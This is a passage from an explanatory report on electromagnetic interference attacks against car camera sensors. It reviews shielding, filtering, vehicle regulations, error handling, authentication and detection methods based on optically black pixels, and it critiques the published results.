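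Choudhry and Das therefore added a check that rejects harmful repairs. The check needs the detector's output on the clean picture, which a car on the road would not have. If confidence in the repair is low, they recommend relying on other sensors, driving in a restricted mode or stopping safely. A restricted mode could mean a lower speed and no lane changes towards the side with the blocked camera.

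A vehicle with a human driver also has to give a clear warning when its cameras are impaired. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (Kuai Keji, July 2026) relayed a report by Electrek on an investigation by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. The investigation covered about 3.2 million Teslas and nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which glare, fog or dust had impaired the cameras while the Full Self-Driving system was on. The regulator was also examining a 2024 change that turned the system's warning of degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its sound. The crashes show that impaired cameras are already a safety issue in ordinary traffic, though none involved an attack and they don't prove that radar would have prevented them.

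A safe stop protects the passengers but gives attackers a new goal. Petit and colleagues list forcing a car into its "minimal risk condition", for example a stop on the hard shoulder, among the possible motives for an attack. Forcing a stop is much easier than making a classifier misidentify an object, since tape or a laser pointer may be enough to trigger one. Someone who did this to many vehicles could block a road.

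If a second camera covers the same view from another part of the car, the car can slow down and continue to a safe place when one camera is disabled. An attacker has to disable both cameras to stop it. Making the alarm less sensitive is a poor alternative, because the car would then drive on with a bad picture. At 130 kilometres per hour, it would travel 18 metres while waiting half a second to confirm a fault.

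## Protecting the sensor and cable against electromagnetic injection

Metal shielding and electrical filters weaken interference before it can change a picture, but no published test shows that they stop it completely. A camera therefore also has to handle damaged data sensibly and detect ongoing attacks.

### Shielding and balanced wires

The CCD cameras that Ren and colleagues attacked already had metal cases. To test whether more shielding would help, the researchers added metal plates, shielding fibres, sponges or tin foil to an intact camera. Every material made the injected pattern fainter, metal plates the most and sponge the least, but none removed it. The hue hardly changed, probably because it depends on the ratio of signal strengths in the two types of Bayer row, and a shield weakens both equally.

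A 20 dB shield cuts the induced voltage to a tenth. An injected change of 120 brightness levels then becomes about 12, and an attacker needs 100 times the power to restore the original change.

Ren and colleagues consider complete shielding impractical because the sensor has to receive light. But the lens opening may not be the main leak, because at 100 MHz the wavelength is 3 metres and a hole 1 centimetre wide lets little of the field through. Cables that pass through even a good metal housing can carry interference inside, so their shields need a firm connection to the housing. The power wires also need filters, because *CamPI* injected interference through the power supply.

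Moderate shielding should help a digital camera link more than an analogue circuit. In the earlier example, interference of 300 millivolts on one wire and 550 on the other changed the difference from +200 to −50. A shield that halved both induced voltages would leave a difference of +75, so the receiver would still read a 1. Jiang and colleagues call shielding the transmission lines the first and most effective step, although they found the shielding in the products they tested disappointing.

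Better balance between the two wires also helps. If they picked up 500 and 550 millivolts, the difference between them would still be positive, at +150 millivolts, provided the receiver could tolerate the voltage rise on both wires. A shorter link exposes less wire to interference, but length also affects resonance, so a manufacturer has to measure the benefit on the finished camera.

### Low-pass filters

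Ren and colleagues also suggest putting an analogue low-pass filter in front of the converter, but they do not report testing one. The filter passes slow changes in voltage and weakens fast ones, so it could weaken the injected signal, which usually has a higher frequency than the pixel rate. Many cameras already have an optical low-pass filter, which blurs fine detail slightly to prevent false patterns, but it filters light and does not stop radio waves.

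A simple filter would probably achieve less than they expect. In the example CCD sensor, each pixel lasts 50 nanoseconds, and the camera measures its output twice in that time. The voltage therefore has about 25 nanoseconds to settle before each measurement. A simple filter needs about seven time constants to settle to within one part in 1,024, so its time constant can be at most 3.6 nanoseconds. This gives a cutoff frequency of

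*f*_c = 1 / (2π · 3.6 ns) ≈ 44 MHz.

At the frequency *f*, the filter passes this share of the voltage:

1 / √(1 + (*f* / *f*_c)²)

At 60 MHz, one of the frequencies in the earlier example, the filter still passes 59% of the induced voltage. The share falls to a tenth only at about 440 MHz. A lower cutoff would mix each pixel with the one before it and blur the picture. Steeper filters tend to settle more slowly. The filter must also sit right next to the converter, because it cannot remove a voltage induced in the wiring between them.

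A low-pass filter cannot be used on a digital camera link. Each lane can carry hundreds of millions of bits per second or more, so the image data occupy many of the same frequencies as the interference.

### Why passing a compatibility test is not enough

Manufacturers test electronics for electromagnetic compatibility, meaning that a device doesn't disturb others too much and keeps working despite ordinary interference. In an immunity test, a laboratory exposes the device to a field of known strength over a range of frequencies and checks that it keeps working. Zhang and colleagues point out that attacks have succeeded against devices with the shielding, filtering and grounding that compatibility rules call for.

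One reason is that an attacker's transmitter may expose the camera to a stronger field than the tests do. Laboratories typically test vehicle equipment at tens of volts per metre. A 3-watt transmitter that radiates equally in all directions produces about 9 volts per metre at 1 metre, but about 190 at 5 centimetres, according to the free-space formula. The formula is only rough so close to an antenna, but it suggests that a test can give some assurance against a weak transmitter across the room and much less against one attached to the camera.

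The test signal and the definition of failure also affect the result. Aliasing can depend on an exact frequency, which a test may skip if it changes frequency in large steps. A standard test signal is also not synchronised with the camera's frames. If the laboratory checks only that the camera keeps delivering video, a camera that produces a picture with purple bands may pass.

### Rules for vehicles

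*UN Regulation No. 10* (2019), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), governs the electromagnetic compatibility of vehicles in countries that apply it. An older version in EUR-Lex (2012), the European Union's legal database, requires immunity for functions that directly control the vehicle or protect its occupants and other road users.

A newer series of amendments took effect in June 2025. According to Applus+ Laboratories' *Key Changes in ECE R.10 Revision 007* (2025), a summary by a testing company, the amendments extend immunity tests to 6 GHz and add failure criteria for automated driving systems. The wider range does little against the known attacks on cameras because most of them used frequencies between about 20 MHz and 1 GHz.

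The amendments also accept tests under ISO 11452-11 in a reverberation chamber, a metal room in which reflections expose the device from many directions. These tests could reveal weaknesses that a test from one side would miss, since Ren's and Zhang's teams both found that the angle of the antenna changed the strength of the effect.

Regulators are also starting to consider the sensors themselves. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R10* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes a draft from April 2026. The draft would extend the immunity requirements to the performance of sensors for automated driving and add a test with the driving system active. This test might catch a camera that still sends video but no longer shows the road correctly.

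Deliberate attacks fall under a separate rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). Before a vehicle type can gain approval, its manufacturer has to do the following:

- assess the risks to the vehicle type exhaustively, including relevant risks that the regulation does not list
- put proportionate protections in place and test them
- detect and prevent attacks, and record data for later investigation

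The approval authority then checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections. The manufacturer must also report on new attacks at least once a year.

The regulation defines cyber security as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, which seems broad enough to include electromagnetic injection, but its general requirements do not set a field strength or test procedure for it. A manufacturer that rates the risk as low may therefore do little about it. The regulation mentions ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cyber security engineering in road vehicles, and ISO 26262, but only as examples of what the authority's experts should know.

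### Keeping a lost row's place

The purple bands on the Raspberry Pi appear mainly because the receiver closes the gap left by each lost row, which shifts the rows after it. If the receiver left the gap empty instead, all later rows would keep their correct position and colours, which should prevent most of the damage.

The receiver or the image processor can then fill in the missing row. If row 5 is missing, row 3 can replace it because it has the same colour filters, though the average of rows 3 and 7 is usually better. Row 4 would be a poor choice because it would put green readings where the processor expects blue ones. The camera should also mark the row as estimated and count such rows, because a sudden increase may indicate an attack.

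Filling gaps is harder if the interference destroys a packet's header, because the receiver may not detect that a row is missing. It then needs row numbers or exact timing to find the gap. Microchip's *Error Detection* describes a receiver that checks for out-of-order rows, mismatched row-start and row-end markers, and checksum errors.

Some other receivers handle corrupted data differently from the Raspberry Pi. Texas Instruments (2024) documents a processor that by default stops the whole video stream after a checksum error in a row of pixels, but in another mode continues with the frame and raises an error flag. A chip for long links in cars cuts the frame short so that no corrupted data reach the processor, according to its data sheet (Texas Instruments, 2017).

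| Response to a damaged row | Result |
|---|---|
| Discard it and close the gap (Raspberry Pi) | False colours, and everything below moves up |
| Stop the stream (Texas Instruments processor, default) | No picture |
| Continue and raise a flag (same processor, other mode) | Depends on what the software does next |
| Cut the frame short (Texas Instruments link chip) | An incomplete frame that the processor can discard |
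| Keep the row's place and fill it | One slightly inaccurate row |

The link chip's standard response makes purple bands less likely in cars that use it, though nobody has published a test of this. It also makes the video easier to interrupt, because an attacker who damages one row in every frame could prevent any frame from arriving complete. Filling in single damaged rows avoids this problem but fails when a long burst destroys a large block. The receiver should then mark the block as unknown so that the software can rely on other sensors. It should also clear its memory before each frame, because an empty strip is safer than an old picture of the road.

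Jiang and colleagues recommend that manufacturers follow the error-handling advice of the MIPI Alliance, the industry group behind CSI-2. They did not test a camera with improved error handling.

### What authentication can detect

A checksum reveals accidental damage, but anyone who can rewrite the data can also calculate a new checksum. With cryptographic authentication, the sensor calculates a short tag from the image data and a secret key, and the processor repeats the calculation to check the tag. Someone without the key cannot produce the right tag for altered data.

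The MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* defines such a system for CSI-2, initially for cars. The sensor and the processor first authenticate each other and set up a secure session. The protection then covers the whole route between them, including any bridges. Sensors with little computing power can use tags alone, while others can also encrypt the picture. The designer can send a tag with each message or once per frame, and can leave parts of the frame unprotected.

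Version 2.0 of a companion specification, from April 2024, contains the security functions. It also offers safety functions, which the MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE* lists: a checksum, a frame counter that reveals lost or repeated frames, and a timeout. In December 2025 the alliance added protection for the commands that the processor sends to the sensor, according to its article *What's New in MIPI Security*. The same article announces a faster start-up mode with half as many security handshakes, which would help a reversing camera show a picture quickly.

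The table shows what two of these checks can detect:

| Event | Checksum for each row | Authentication tag |
|---|---|---|
| Interference damages a row on the link | Almost always detected | Detected if the tag covers the row |
| A whole row goes missing | Not detected unless the receiver also counts rows | Detected if one tag covers the whole frame |
| Someone replaces the camera or rewrites the data | Not detected | Detected |
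| Interference changes a voltage before digitisation | Not detected | Not detected |

If interference changes a value before digitisation, the sensor calculates a valid authentication tag for the changed value, just as it would a valid checksum. Authentication therefore cannot detect the false pictures in CCD cameras, or the rainbow bands in CMOS cameras if those bands have an analogue cause.

Authentication adds little to a checksum and a row counter against purple bands, because an attacker who damages rows at random with radio waves is not trying to forge them. A single tag for the frame also shows that something is wrong but not where, which separate tags can show. Authentication is mainly useful for stopping people who have access to the cable or who install a counterfeit camera.

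### Looking for signs of forgery

Software can also search the finished picture for signs of manipulation. Ren and colleagues tried two of other researchers' programs for detecting edited photographs. Noiseprint uses a neural network to extract the faint pattern that a camera model leaves in its pictures, and areas where the pattern differs are suspicious. ManTraNet is a neural network trained to locate many types of manipulation.

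Noiseprint mostly failed. In two of the four examples the researchers show, it marked areas that did not match the injected pattern, and in the other two it found nothing. ManTraNet detected the attack in most cases but also marked scattered spots elsewhere in the picture, which Ren and colleagues suspect came from weaker interference at multiples of the attack frequency.

Both programs easily found an ordinary forgery in which the team had copied part of a picture and pasted it elsewhere. The difference makes sense because a pasted area has gone through the camera's processing separately from its new surroundings, and Noiseprint looks for this kind of mismatch. An injected pattern passes through the same converter, demosaicing and compression as the scene around it.

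The result for ManTraNet is promising but weak, because Ren and colleagues report neither its detection rate nor its false alarm rate on genuine pictures.

Jiang and colleagues proposed a simpler way to detect purple bands, by measuring the colour difference between pictures. They recorded six groups of 30 normal and 30 attacked pictures. In one group, the average difference between normal pictures was 1.12, and an attack raised it to as much as 3.97. But a passing red bus also changes the colours between pictures, and they do not report an error rate for moving scenes.

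### A detector based on optically black pixels

Optically black pixels avoid this problem because their readings do not depend on the scene. Zhang and colleagues built a detector for CMOS cameras that compares these readings with a threshold.

Let *N*(*x*) be the probability that the noise in a black pixel is at most *x*. If the camera raises an alarm whenever a reading exceeds the threshold θ, the false-alarm rate for one reading is the probability that noise alone exceeds it:

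false-alarm rate = 1 − *N*(θ)

The designer chooses θ so that this rate is small. The paper's formula instead sets *N*(θ) equal to the small tolerance, which would cause an alarm at almost every clean reading. This appears to be a notation error, since the experiments use sensible thresholds.

An attack that adds δ to the reading escapes detection with probability *N*(θ − δ). If clean readings stay close to 16 and the threshold is 22, a signal that adds 10 triggers an alarm almost every time, while one that adds 2 rarely does.

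The threshold also has to account for the number of pixels. Zhang and colleagues initially flagged a picture if any reading in 16 columns exceeded the threshold. On a sensor with 1,944 rows, that is 31,104 readings per picture. If the readings are independent, keeping false alarms to 2.5% of pictures requires that each reading have only about an 8 in 10 million probability of exceeding the threshold by chance.

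The researchers obtained their main results with a different measure, the standard deviation of all the black pixels in a picture, which describes how widely the readings spread around their average. In their recordings, it rose from an average of 1.5 without an attack to 40 with one.

### Results on four sensors

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on four CMOS sensors connected to a Raspberry Pi:

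| Sensor | Columns of black pixels | Threshold for the standard deviation | AUC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 16 | 3.0 | 0.996 | 2.7% |
| IMX219 | 16 | 4.6 | 0.980 | 4.2% |
| IMX708 | 4 | 5.8 | 0.992 | 0.9% |
| IMX378 | 4 | 4.7 | 0.991 | 1.2% |

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked picture has a higher standard deviation than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The equal error rate is the detector's error rate at the threshold where it misses attacked pictures as often as it flags clean ones.

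These are good results for such a simple method. The calculation takes 0.135 milliseconds per picture on a Raspberry Pi, or 0.4% of the time between frames at 30 frames per second. The method worked at every cable length and antenna angle tested. At low power, the black pixels reacted even when the stripes in the picture were barely visible, so an attacker could not easily disturb the picture without disturbing them too.

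A rate of 2.7% is far too high for an alarm, however. At 30 frames per second, it would cause about 49 false alarms a minute. To limit false alarms to one a day, a camera that checks each frame separately would need a rate of about 1 in 2.6 million. A higher threshold or a vote over several frames could lower the rate, but Zhang and colleagues do not measure how many attacks the detector would then miss. They also tuned each threshold on the same pictures they used to report the error rate, so the detector would probably do somewhat worse on new pictures.

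The team compared the method with two kinds of machine learning, which separated attacked from clean pictures almost perfectly. The neural network took 100 to 200 milliseconds per picture, too long for video at 30 frames per second. Its perfect score is also less impressive because the training and test sets could contain strips from the same picture. The researchers had cut each of 90 street pictures into 100 narrow strips before dividing the strips between the two sets.

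### Can an attack escape for a whole second?

Zhang and colleagues argue that even a 2.7% chance of escape is harmless in a video. An attacker who wants to stay hidden for one second at 30 frames per second has to escape 30 times, and they put the probability at

0.027³⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

This calculation is valid only if the result in each frame is independent of the others. A steady, weak signal would affect the black pixels in much the same way in every frame, so if it stays below the threshold once, it will probably stay below it the next time. In the extreme case, a signal that escapes detection in one frame escapes it in all of them, and the probability that it does so for a whole second is still 2.7%.

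At several frequencies in the study, the black pixels reacted much less than at others, although coloured stripes still appeared. An attacker with a camera of the same model could look for settings that the detector tends to miss. Zhang and colleagues judged the weakest attacks by the visible stripes and did not run object detectors on them, so it is unknown whether such a weak signal would still mislead a vision model.

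The same objection applies to false alarms. The paper gives the same tiny probability for 30 false alarms in a row, but a radio transmitter near the camera or an overheated sensor could disturb every frame for minutes.

### Short bursts and missing rows

The paper also contains a formula for the number of affected rows. If *r* rows are affected and the noise in each is independent, the attack escapes with probability

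(*N*(θ − δ))ʳ.

If each affected row has a 90% chance of escaping detection, an attack on 50 rows goes unnoticed only 0.5% of the time. But a purple band takes only two lost rows, one to start it and one to end it, and an attack on two rows goes unnoticed 81% of the time.

The shortest signal that Zhang and colleagues tested lasted 6.7 milliseconds, a fifth of a frame. The bursts with which Jiang and colleagues placed their bands were more than sixty times shorter. Such a burst might disturb only three of 1,944 rows. If the standard deviation is 1.5 in the clean rows and 40 in those three, the value for the whole picture is

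√(1.5² + (3 / 1,944) · 40²) ≈ 2.2,

which is below the threshold of 3.0. The detector would miss the attack even though the three rows are clearly abnormal. Checking each row separately, as the researchers did in their first test, would suit short bursts better.

Timing the signal within a row probably won't let an attacker avoid the black pixels, because most CMOS sensors digitise a whole row at once. Zhang and colleagues add that the next row is already collecting light at that time, so the signal may affect its black pixels too.

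The loss of a whole row is harder to detect from black pixels, because when the receiver discards a damaged row, it discards that row's black pixels too, and those in the remaining rows may look normal. The detector then has to rely on other disturbances from the same signal, such as scattered false pixel values. A camera should therefore count lost rows as well as check the black pixels.

### Imitation black pixels and untested conditions

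Manufacturers rarely give users access to the real black pixels. Zhang and colleagues imitated them by covering ordinary pixels with opaque material and reading their raw values. This is a reasonable substitute, but real black pixels lie at the edge of the array and often have a metal cover on the chip, so they may pick up interference differently. Some sensors may also correct the black level internally, so the raw readings would never reach the processor.

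To use the method, a manufacturer would have to build the check into the image signal processor or make the readings available to other software. Zhang and colleagues say that a leading sensor manufacturer and a leading vendor in Asia have confirmed this is feasible, but they do not report a test on a finished product.

The tests also left out several ordinary conditions. The sensors were between 14 and 50 °C, but a camera behind a windscreen in summer can get hotter, and heat increases the noise in dark pixels. The study did not vary the gain, which a camera raises at night and which also amplifies noise. It also did not test cameras near phones, radios or electric motors. The threshold is set in software, so the camera could adjust it for temperature and gain. But if the threshold adapted automatically to any lasting disturbance, an attacker could avoid detection by raising the signal slowly.

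### Why CCD cameras need their own tests

Ren and colleagues briefly suggest watching the optically black pixels in CCD cameras too, but they do not test the idea. Zhang and colleagues warn that their row-based method may not work on CCD cameras.

A CCD sensor reads its pixels one at a time, so an attacker who can change the signal from pixel to pixel could switch it off while the sensor reads the black pixels. If the example sensor had 16 black pixels in each row, reading them would take 0.8 microseconds, and the attacker could then resume drawing. If the attacker transmits a constant wave instead, the resulting stripes should also appear in the black pixels.

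Unpredictable timing might close this gap. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier defences that add a secret pattern to a sensor's signal and then check whether the pattern is intact. They also note that earlier defences mostly protect simple sensors, such as thermometers and microphones, and are hard to transfer to a chip with millions of pixels. A convincing test on a CCD camera would need an attacker who knows where the black pixels are and tries to leave them undisturbed.
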